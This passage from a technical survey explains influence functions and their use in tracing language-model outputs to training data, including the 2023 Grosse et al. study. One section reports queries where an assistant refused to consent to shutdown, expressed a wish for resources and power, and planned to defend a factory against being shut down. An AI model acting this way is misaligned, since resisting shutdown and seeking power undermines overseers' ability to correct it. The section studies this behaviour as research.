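Further training on new text weakened the effect of contamination, as did random sampling. When models chose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, scores fell by a factor of up to 40 with heavy contamination and about 2 with little or none. One wrong token can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution.

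Contamination can also enter after pretraining. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked examples that included three copies of six benchmarks. It scored 10.8 points higher on average than a model trained on a similar number of clean examples. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored higher still, so a large gain on a public test does not by itself prove a leak.

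A capacity calculation cannot rule out that a model has memorised a benchmark. The MATH test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, or 4 million bits at 2.7 bits per token. That is less than a thousandth of the capacity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so even a model with room for only a small part of its training data can store a whole benchmark. Before extending a trend in benchmark scores, a forecaster should check whether it also holds on new problems of similar difficulty, or on the old problems with their numbers changed.

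## Influence functions on models of up to 52 billion parameters

When a model repeats a passage word for word, researchers can find the source by searching its training data. Most answers match no training text, so a search doesn't show what the model learned them from. Researchers can instead use influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had more weight. Statisticians devised the technique in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on an analysis, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. Researchers had tried it on networks of up to 300 million parameters before *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to four Anthropic language models, the largest with 52 billion.

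### Deriving the influence function

Suppose that training finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples:

R(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now add an example z with a small weight ε. The best parameters then depend on ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇R(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

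H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the average loss curves around the minimum. Solving for the derivative gives the influence of z on the parameters:

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

One extra copy of z has weight 1/N, so it changes the parameters by about −(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*). Removing a copy changes them by the same amount in the opposite direction. Researchers usually care less about the parameters than about some output f, such as the log-probability of an answer. By the chain rule, the influence on f is

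influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The simplest case is estimating a mean. Let the loss be L(z, θ) = ½(z − θ)², so the best θ is the mean m of the data. The second derivative is 1, and the gradient for a new point z is −(z − m). The formula gives dθ*/dε = z − m, so adding the point shifts the estimate by about (z − m)/N. The exact shift is (z − m)/(N + 1). If four numbers have a mean of 5 and we add a 15, the formula predicts a shift of 2.5, and the true shift is 2. With 1,000 numbers and the same mean and added point, the predicted shift is 0.0100 and the true shift is 0.00999.

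With many parameters, the inverse Hessian adjusts for curvature. If the loss's curvature is 100 times as high in one direction as in another, the same gradient moves the parameters 100 times as far in the flatter direction. A cruder method skips this adjustment and takes the dot product of the two gradients.

### Why the derivation fails for neural networks

The derivation assumes that there is one best set of parameters and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a large language model, because many parameter settings can fit the data equally well and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

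The first problem appears if we write the estimate in the previous example as the sum of two parameters, a + b. Every pair that adds up to m is equally good, so the loss is completely flat along the line of such pairs and the Hessian has no inverse. In practice, researchers add a small number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In this example, the predicted shift in a + b is then 2/(2 + λ) times the original one, or about 95% of it when λ = 0.1. The method works again, but it no longer estimates quite the same thing.

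*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) worked out what influence functions do estimate by dividing the mismatch between their estimates and actual retraining into five parts. Two are errors in the calculation, which come from treating the response as linear and from solving the equations approximately. The other three arise because the formula describes a different experiment, one that starts from the finished network instead of a random one, uses damping to hold the parameters near their current values, and leaves out the effect of training for longer. These three accounted for most of the mismatch on every task. In a small transformer language model, the effect of longer training was the largest part.

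They proposed comparing influence estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead. Let θˢ be the parameters at the end of training, whether or not the loss has reached a minimum. The PBRF is

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes in the network's outputs on its training data. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which compares the new output ŷ with the old output ŷˢ:

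Dᵢ = Lᵢ(ŷ) − Lᵢ(ŷˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(ŷˢ)ᵀ(ŷ − ŷˢ)

For the squared loss in the earlier example, this is half the squared difference between the two outputs. For a language model, it measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved. The last term penalises changes in the parameters.

When ε is zero, both penalties are smallest at θˢ, so the current parameters are the minimum by construction. The same differentiation as before then gives

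dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

Here I is the identity matrix, and G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, is the average of JᵀH_ŷJ over the training data. J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and H_ŷ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. G never has negative curvature for the usual losses, so adding λI always makes it invertible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that this formula gives the exact influence for the PBRF, although researchers first adopted it to approximate the classical influence.

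Bae and colleagues tested the idea on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They deleted 20 training examples, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates of the change in test loss with the actual changes. The table gives the correlations.

| Network | Retrained from the original random start | Trained further from the finished network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
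| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, most of the correlations with retraining cannot be distinguished from zero. The match with the PBRF is much better, but somewhat weaker when measured by rank, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.77 for LeNet, VGG13 and ResNet-20. Rank correlation matters because researchers mainly use influence scores to rank training examples.

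Whether the PBRF is a good substitute depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that tasks such as finding mislabelled examples don't require the exact result of retraining, and that the effect of longer training is only a nuisance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also presents the PBRF as a repair, reporting that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. But the PBRF only describes small changes around a finished network. If a text helped an induction head form early in training, the finished network already has the head, and giving the text slightly more weight would not reveal that it had helped. Grosse and colleagues expected their estimates to miss the formation of such circuits and the kind of reorganisation seen in grokking.

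### How EK-FAC makes the inverse affordable

If G covered every parameter of a 52-billion-parameter model, it would contain about 2.7 × 10²¹ numbers, far too many to store or invert. The standard method before 2023, LiSSA, approximates the product of G's inverse and a single gradient without building the matrix. It does this through repeated steps, often thousands, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Researchers must repeat the process for every answer they want to explain.

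Grosse and colleagues instead used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which replaces G with an approximation that is easy to invert. The method came from research on faster training. Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced the basic version, K-FAC, in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, and George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) added the eigenvalue correction in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*.

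The method first ignores interactions between layers, which splits G into one block per layer. Each block is still enormous, since a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights and its block has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries.

K-FAC then splits each block into two much smaller matrices. The gradient for the weight that connects input i to output j is aᵢsⱼ, where aᵢ is the value of the input and sⱼ is the gradient at the output. Each entry of the block is therefore an average of four such numbers multiplied together. K-FAC assumes that the inputs are independent of the gradients, which allows it to average them separately:

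average(aᵢ aₖ sⱼ sₗ) ≈ average(aᵢ aₖ) × average(sⱼ sₗ)

In matrix form, this is

G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S

where A holds the averages for the inputs and S those for the gradients. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S. In the example layer, A has 17 million entries and S has 268 million. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so a computer only has to invert the two small matrices.

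The independence assumption can give the wrong curvature. Take a layer with a single weight, and suppose that a² is 1 and s² is 9 for half of the tokens, and the reverse for the other half. K-FAC estimates the curvature as 5 × 5 = 25, but the true average of a²s² is 9. EK-FAC corrects errors of this sort. It takes the eigenvectors of A and S, which together define a set of directions in the space of the layer's weights, and measures the average squared gradient along each direction:

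G_layer ≈ Q Λ Qᵀ

Q contains the directions, and Λ contains the measured values, which are the corrected eigenvalues. George and colleagues proved that, for the directions in Q, these values minimize the sum of squared errors over all entries of G, so EK-FAC is never worse than K-FAC by this measure. They also caution that a better approximation of G does not guarantee a better result after inversion.

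Damping is simple in this form, because adding λ to the matrix only adds λ to each eigenvalue:

(G_layer + λI)⁻¹ ≈ Q (Λ + λI)⁻¹ Qᵀ

Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. This reduces the estimated change by 9% in a direction with average curvature, and by a factor of 11 in a direction with a hundredth of that curvature.

In a language model, the same weights process every token, so the gradient for a passage is a sum over its tokens. Grosse and colleagues computed A and S as if the tokens were independent, but measured the corrected eigenvalues from these summed gradients. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they also split A and S into two blocks each to save memory. In tests on a smaller model, such a split slightly changed the influence estimates.

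*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compared its influence estimates with the PBRF on several small datasets and on an 810-million-parameter language model, for which the PBRF could only be approximated. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than multiplying gradients without a curvature correction. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several answers to explain. The comparison could not be repeated on the largest model, which produced most of the study's striking examples.

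### Searching the training text

Each query to the method consists of a prompt and a completion. The output f is the log-probability the model assigns to the completion given the prompt. Many of the queries came from conversations with an early version of Anthropic's AI assistant. The study used four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four had only been pretrained.

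EK-FAC removes one bottleneck, but the method still needs the gradient of every training passage it considers. Computing these gradients for a whole pretraining dataset would take as much compute as pretraining, and at first sight the researchers would have to repeat the process for each query. They tried narrowing the search to the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This took little compute, but it missed the cases they found most interesting, in which the model had learned from a text with a similar theme but different words.

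They therefore scanned unfiltered text and computed each training gradient only once for many queries. To fit the queries in memory together, they greatly compressed each query's curvature-corrected gradients, with almost no effect on the scores. In *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, a talk about the project, Grosse (2023) said that each batch held about 50 queries.

To decide how much text to scan, they estimated how many unfiltered passages they would need to search to find ten that scored as high as the top ten from the filtered search. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries. In most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens.

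### How much one passage matters

An influence of 1 means that adding one copy of a passage to the training data would raise the log-probability of the completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the highest influence scores for eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, and none reached 1. Even scores above 0.1, which correspond to a probability increase of about 11%, were rare. If the loss on a whole completion is 60, a passage with an influence of 0.1 would lower it to 59.9.

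Influence was very uneven across training passages. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, so very influential passages were rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Grosse and colleagues call the percentages a crude measure because they leave out passages with negative influence. If many small positive and negative effects cancel out, the true concentration could be higher.

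The researchers concluded that the answers they studied came from the combined effect of many passages. The low scores alone are weak evidence for this, because memorised text can also have low scores. In one check, they gave the models the openings of six famous texts, which the models could complete from memory. The most influential passages always contained the exact words, but the top passage's influence on the 52-billion-parameter model was 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address and only 0.009 for the first line of *Anna Karenina*. A model that has already memorised a sentence from many copies gains little from one more.

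The content of the top passages provides better evidence. Apart from famous quotations, the researchers found no clear case in which the assistant had copied a sentence, or the flow of ideas in a paragraph, from a passage. They relied partly on the filtered search, which is good at finding near-copies because it looks for shared words.

### From shared words to shared themes

The most consistent change with model size was in the kind of text that had high influence. In the "shutdown" query, a person tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it enjoys living and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was a news report about a government that had "no right to continue existing"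 without a majority.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from the novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which the ship's computer Hal seems lonely and asks why the crew has to leave. The next described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Both are about wanting to survive or not wanting to be left, though neither shares much wording with the query.

The "trade" query asks the assistant whether its helpfulness and harmlessness modules should make a deal, taking turns to get their way. The assistant calls this a terrible idea that would start a race to the bottom. The most influential training passage for the smallest model was a comment about parody that contained the phrase "race to the bottom". For the largest model, it was an article on how to design a cleaning robot's objectives so that it avoids causing damage.

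The table gives further examples, with the influence scores in brackets.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| School word problem about selling clips | Legal text about the clips in a lift accident (0.411) | Worked calculation of average numbers of friends (0.081) |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C (0.149) | Binary search in another programming language (0.015) |
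| Comic false answer about Canada's prime minister | Text about a rock band named in the answer (2.570) | Satire about local politics after Brexit (0.096) |
| What economists use to measure inflation | Economics text that names the right index (0.122) | Economics text that names the right index (0.055) |

The last row is an exception to the pattern. For simple facts, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the information needed.

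The scores are also lower at 52 billion parameters in every row, by a factor of 2 to 27. A larger model may depend less on any one passage because it has learned the same thing from many others, or the scores may be lower simply because it gave the completion a higher probability to begin with.

Grosse and colleagues chose these examples, and some were not the highest-ranked results. For the clips problem, they skipped several passages of repeated words, and the binary search program was the third result for the largest model. They also set aside passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, and they did not know whether the scores were errors. Filtering out results that look irrelevant makes the remaining ones look more meaningful. As a partial check, they asked paid readers to summarise the top passages for seven queries, and the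 readers found most of the passages relevant. A passage can still score highly because of some other feature it shares with the query, a problem that *Under the Influence* (2026) raises about later studies of this kind.

A test across languages relied less on people's interpretation of the passages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each of two queries, the shutdown query and a simple question about what water is made of. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the same passages' influence again. It was close to zero for the smallest model and grew with model size. In the talk, Grosse described the influence across languages at 52 billion parameters as equal to the influence within English. The result covers only two queries, but a passage cannot score highly in this test just because it repeats the query's words.

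The researchers could also divide each score among the layers of the network, because EK-FAC treats the layers separately. Across 50 queries taken together, the influence on the largest model was spread almost evenly from the lowest layers to the highest. But for facts and famous quotations, more of the influence came from the upper layers, while for mathematics, code and translation, more came from the middle ones. When the researchers counted only the middle layers, the top passages shared themes with the query. With only the upper or lower layers, they shared words. Earlier studies often computed influence for the last layer alone to save time, so they would have missed the more abstract matches.

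### When the order of words is reversed

Influence estimates also revealed a surprising weakness involving the order of phrases. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the top passages always mentioned the first president before the name. Since this may have been because most text uses that order, Grosse and colleagues tested invented facts, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". They wrote variations of the sentence and estimated how much each would influence the model if it were in the training data.

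Rewording the sentence hardly changed its influence, as long as the name still came last. Removing the name reduced the influence almost to zero. A sentence that began with the name, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", had less influence than the original. Deleting everything after the name in this version made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone, and the model had learned nothing from the sentence about who was president.

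The same happened with an invented chemical substance and with translation. For a query that asked for a translation from English into Mandarin, one training passage had an influence of 0.116 when each English sentence came before its translation. Reversing the order reduced the influence to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation. A transformer processes the preceding words starting in its lowest layers, but it works out the details of the next word in its upper layers. When "George Washington" comes first in a training sentence, the update mostly changes how the lower layers represent the name. Producing the name as an answer depends on the upper layers, which that update leaves largely unchanged.

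They warned that the result was about influence functions and that full training might overcome the limitation in ways a local estimate cannot capture. Other researchers soon found the same limitation, now known as the reversal curse, by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts in one order and testing it in the other. For a forecaster, this kind of result is the most useful in the study because it predicts a specific failure that others can test for by training a model.

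### Imitation or planning

The shutdown query was one of three in which the assistant talked like an AI that resists human control. In another, a person asked for a plan to make many paperclips and told the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent. The assistant's plan included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. In the third, the assistant was asked about its goals and said it wanted to gather resources and power.

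For the largest model, the top passages for the paperclip and goals queries were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI, and many discussed a well-known thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips regardless of the consequences. The wording of the question also seems to have mattered, since Grosse reported that the assistant did not respond this way when someone asked about staplers.

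Grosse and colleagues take this as support for the view that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training text. If the assistant had planned its answers, they would have expected texts about complex plans among the top results, and they found none. They call this absence weak evidence, because a general planning skill might come from so many texts that none stands out. They prefer imitation mainly because it is the simpler explanation for the cases they examined.

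Such behaviour can be harmful even when it is imitation. As Grosse noted, anything a model writes affects what it writes next, so a stated wish to avoid shutdown could influence its later actions if it is able to take any.

### What the results mean for forecasting

Grosse and colleagues asked whether models solve problems by repeating and splicing passages from their training data or by combining stored knowledge in new ways. They wrote that the answer would have substantial implications for forecasts of AI progress, and Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of the study, makes the same connection. If models could only repeat and splice, a forecaster could predict many of their failures by checking which problems have no close match in the training text. If models can combine knowledge in new ways, a forecaster using that method would underestimate what the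 next model can do.

The absence of near-copies and the growing influence across languages both suggest that the models recombine what they learned, and limited storage capacity also rules out word-for-word recall of most training text. But the study provides no numerical measure of how abstract a model's learning is, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. It also covers only four models, which may differ in many ways besides the number of parameters. For example, the larger ones may simply predict text better. And because the method needs a finished model, it can explain an existing ability but cannot reveal one that a larger model has yet to acquire.

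The researchers examined pretrained models, while the answers came from a larger assistant that had also been trained on human preferences. Their influence scores can therefore help explain why a pretrained model might give a particular answer, but not why the finished assistant gave that answer rather than another.

They also calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and held the attention heads fixed. These layers contain most of a transformer's parameters, but induction heads and similar mechanisms are in the attention heads. Including attention would not fully solve this, because the method assumes outputs respond linearly to parameter changes, but an induction head only works once several sets of parameters have changed together.

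Finally, they searched only part of the pretraining text and probably missed passages with higher scores than the ones they report. This weakens any claim that a model worked out a solution for itself, since the unsearched text could contain a close match. For this reason, Grosse named an efficient search of the whole training set as a goal. It would let researchers check whether a programming problem that a model has solved, or a very similar one, was in its training data.

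## How far influence estimates can be trusted

Grosse and colleagues based their conclusions on scores that involve several approximations, and they could not check those scores on their largest model. Researchers can test an influence score in three ways:

- **Approximation:** does it match a more exact calculation of the local effect that the formula describes?
- **Retraining:** does it predict how the model would behave after training on different data?
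- **Source-finding:** does it pick out the examples that taught the model a behaviour?

An influence score can accurately predict the effect of removing a passage from the training data but fail to identify the passages that taught the model a fact. If a hundred passages state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so a score that predicts the effect of removal correctly will be close to zero for all of them.

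### Agreement with a more exact calculation

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the approximation test on a tiny transformer with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers they analysed. For each of ten test passages, they ranked 500 training passages by influence and compared the rankings with those from conjugate gradient, a slow iterative method that does not need EK-FAC's simplified curvature matrix.

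| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradient | Time per test passage |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, multilayer perceptron layers only | 0.523 | 2.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | 1.25 hours |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.219 | 5.8 seconds |
| Conjugate gradient | – | 15 minutes |

EK-FAC also needs more than an hour of preparation, but only once per model. It gave the best match for the computation it used, although with a correlation of 0.61 it still ranks many passages in the wrong order. The result for the multilayer perceptron layers is the most relevant to the work of Grosse and colleagues, who also left out the attention layers. Even a perfect match would only show that EK-FAC solves the influence equation accurately, and the equation itself may not predict the results of retraining.

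### Predicting the result of retraining

The linear datamodelling score measures how well influence estimates predict retraining. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and train a new model on each subset. They record an output of each model, such as the log-probability of an answer. The predicted output for a subset S is the sum of the influence scores τᵢ of the examples in it:

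prediction(S) = Σ τᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs. In the imaginary case below, examples A, B, C and D have influence scores of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.

| Examples kept | Prediction | Log-probability after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| A and C | 0.2 | −2.6 |
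| B and D | 0.1 | −2.5 |
| C and D | −0.1 | −3.1 |

The predictions put two neighbouring subsets in the wrong order, which gives a score of 0.8. Because only the order counts, influence estimates that are all ten times too small can still get a perfect score. Summing the estimates is also only valid if the effects of examples add up, and they don't when the examples repeat each other. Chance differences between the retrained models also lower the score unless researchers average several runs for each subset.

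The test needs so many training runs that Bao and colleagues avoided it even for their tiny model, and it is infeasible for a model with 52 billion parameters. They report that a newer method, SOURCE, outperformed influence functions on the smaller language models BERT and GPT-2. SOURCE combines estimates from several points in training instead of relying on the final parameters.

A check that needs less compute is to remove the highest-scoring examples as a group and retrain once. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this with the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity.

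Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, applied the check to pretraining. They trained five language models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested 15 points of English grammar. Each test item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Accuracy on such pairs changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they computed influence on a smooth substitute:

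loss = −log σ(log p(grammatical sentence) − log p(ungrammatical sentence))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the model gives the grammatical sentence a clearly higher score than the ungrammatical one.

For each point of grammar, they used hand-written filters to set aside the sentences that contained the construction itself. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the training data, and retrained from the same initial parameters with the rest of the data in the same order. They tested the new models on pairs they had not used to choose the sentences.

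Removing the chosen sentences lowered accuracy more than removing similar random sentences did, for all 15 points of grammar and all five models. The average extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but on the others by only 0.3.

This is the strongest evidence so far that influence scores can find pretraining text that matters, but it comes from small models. Dai and colleagues also caution that the experiment does not show the scores predict the size of an effect. The drops tended to be largest where the original models were least accurate, so some of the removed sentences may have supported a fragile preference rather than a well-learned rule.

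### Finding the examples that taught a behaviour

*Under the Influence* describes a more direct test of whether influence estimates find the source of a model's answer. The researchers chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one model on all the data and another on the data without the sentences that contained it. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had probably taught the first model those answers. They then counted how many of the removed sentences the estimates ranked among the ten most influential.

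They trained GPT-2-based models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and computed influence for samples of about 5 million sentences. For each item, they ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the correct version than the incorrect one. The table compares the best of three influence methods with BM25, a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rarer words more weight.

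| Property | Top ten sentences with the property, best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" | Up to 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative, such as "anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% | Worse |
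| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

The comparison is unfair to BM25 on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so in this ranking BM25 matches only the country's name. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

Many of the sentences without the full property were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Dai and colleagues found the same kind of indirect evidence. For the choice between "her" and "herself" after a clause with "that", one influential sentence was "Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him." Sentences containing the tested construction never made up more than 34% of the 60,000 most influential, and the median was under 6%. In the 11 cases where they could make the comparison, the indirect sentences met parts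 of the construction's structural definition at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

A low share in the table is therefore not necessarily an error. But a researcher who sees only the top results can't tell which sentences are useful indirect evidence and which are noise. Retraining without the indirect sentences is a way to check, but *Under the Influence* did not do this, and it used a single seed.

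The choice of curvature approximation mattered less than one might expect. K-FAC did best on grammar, and EK-FAC did not clearly improve on it. A method called TrackStar did best on facts.

### Influential text that doesn't state the fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), who developed TrackStar, had already studied facts at a larger scale in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the 160 billion tokens of C4. For the largest model, they searched all 365 million passages for the sources of 5,415 facts, whereas Grosse and colleagues had searched only a sample. To make this possible, they compressed each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers. They also scaled the compressed gradients to the same length so that long or unusual passages would not dominate the results.

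An automatic classifier checked whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. A second test was to train the finished model for one step on the passage and measure how much the probability of the right answer rose. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
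| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was better at finding text that states a fact, but TrackStar found text that changed the model's answer more. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for those TrackStar selected.

The influential passages often supported a guess. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have linked the first name to Ethiopia and then guessed the capital. Other results were noise, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which was about a comics podcast.

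The single training step is a weaker check than retraining. For a small step, the change in the answer's loss is approximately the dot product of two gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. A good result therefore mainly confirms the local approximation and doesn't show that the model would have failed to learn the fact without the passage.

In *Under the Influence*, removing the sentences that linked the two names in a fact lowered accuracy surprisingly little. On facts with enough support in the training data, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% for the general corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia, still far above chance. The filters may have missed some sentences, but the small drop also fits the idea that models guess many facts from associations. Among the ten most influential Wikipedia sentences for each remaining fact, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and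 19% mentioned both.

### Reasoning and factual questions

Ruis and colleagues compared how models answer factual questions with how they work through simple mathematics. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both.

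For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, it appeared twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even counting documents that together contained the separate steps.

Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to slope questions with different numbers. Many of these documents explained how to calculate a slope or did it in code. Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. The most influential documents for different factual questions mostly had little in common. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones,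 after adjustment for how much information each answer contained.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many examples rather than retrieving stored answers. To check whether similar wording explained the pattern, they repeated the analysis with questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning. Those questions mostly showed no shared influence. However, some of the correlation between reasoning questions seemed to come from how the models formatted their steps.

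For arithmetic, the missing answers are weaker evidence than they appear. The sample contained documents with the intermediate results for at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents did not rank highly. However, one would also expect low scores if the model had memorised 3 × 7 = 21 from thousands of copies, as with some of the famous quotations in the 2023 study. The slope results are harder to explain this way, because the exact questions are much less common and the influential documents contained the method.

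Ruis and colleagues also acknowledge the model might depend on rare documents outside their sample, though they consider this unlikely for such simple problems. They did not retrain the model with pretraining documents removed, so their conclusion depends on the content of the top results and the correlations between them.

### Influence that changes during training

An influence score usually describes one checkpoint, often the last. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show that an example can help the model at one stage of training and hurt it at another. They used a Bayesian influence function, which replaces the inverse curvature matrix with a covariance:

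influence of z on f = −Cov(L(z, w), f(w))

The covariance is taken over many slightly different versions, w, of the model's parameters. The method produces these by starting from a checkpoint and taking small random steps that stay nearby and tend toward low loss. If f is the loss on another example, and it rises and falls with the loss on z across these versions, the influence is negative, which means that giving z more weight would lower f. The method works at any checkpoint, including those far from the end of training.

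The formula also predicts when influence should peak. Suppose the model is moving from one way of solving a task to another, and a share p of the sampled versions uses the new one. The change adds this term to the covariance between the losses on examples i and j:

p(1 − p) × (change in loss on i) × (change in loss on j)

If the new solution lowers the two losses by 2 and 1, the term is 0.5 when half the versions use the new solution, 0.18 when 90% do and 0.02 when 99% do. A researcher who looks only at the end of training would miss most of this effect.

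Lee and colleagues tested the idea on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. The network first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. At first, the example of a dog helped the network learn about a sparrow, because both are animals. Later it made learning about the sparrow harder, because the network had to tell mammals from birds. Influence peaked as the network began to learn each distinction.

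They confirmed the pattern by retraining the network without the dog. In another experiment, they removed an example only for short periods, and the loss changed most when they removed it at its predicted peak.

Lee and colleagues grouped tokens in the Pythia language models by their role in the text. Opening and closing brackets and similar marks helped the model predict each other very early in training, but the effect soon reversed. The influence between tokens in repeated sequences began to change at about step 128, grew for roughly 30,000 steps and then fell. It began changing before the point at which Howe found strong induction heads in Pythia, so such a change might give early warning. But Lee and colleagues already knew when induction develops when they interpreted the change, and they did not test it for false alarms.

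They also trained a small language model and gave repeated sequences more weight at different times. The extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads much more when the heads were starting to form than it did earlier. This supports the claim that timing matters, but the theory treats training as a Bayesian process, and its connection to ordinary gradient descent remains unproved.

Chang and colleagues found that passages stating a fact became less common among the top results for the most frequent facts. This may be because influence changes during training. The researchers suggest that the model learns these facts early, so the passages that taught them have little effect on the finished model. Adding up influence over the whole run, as SOURCE does, can recover some of these early effects, but a passage's help at one stage may cancel out its harm at another.

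### Do larger models generalise more abstractly?

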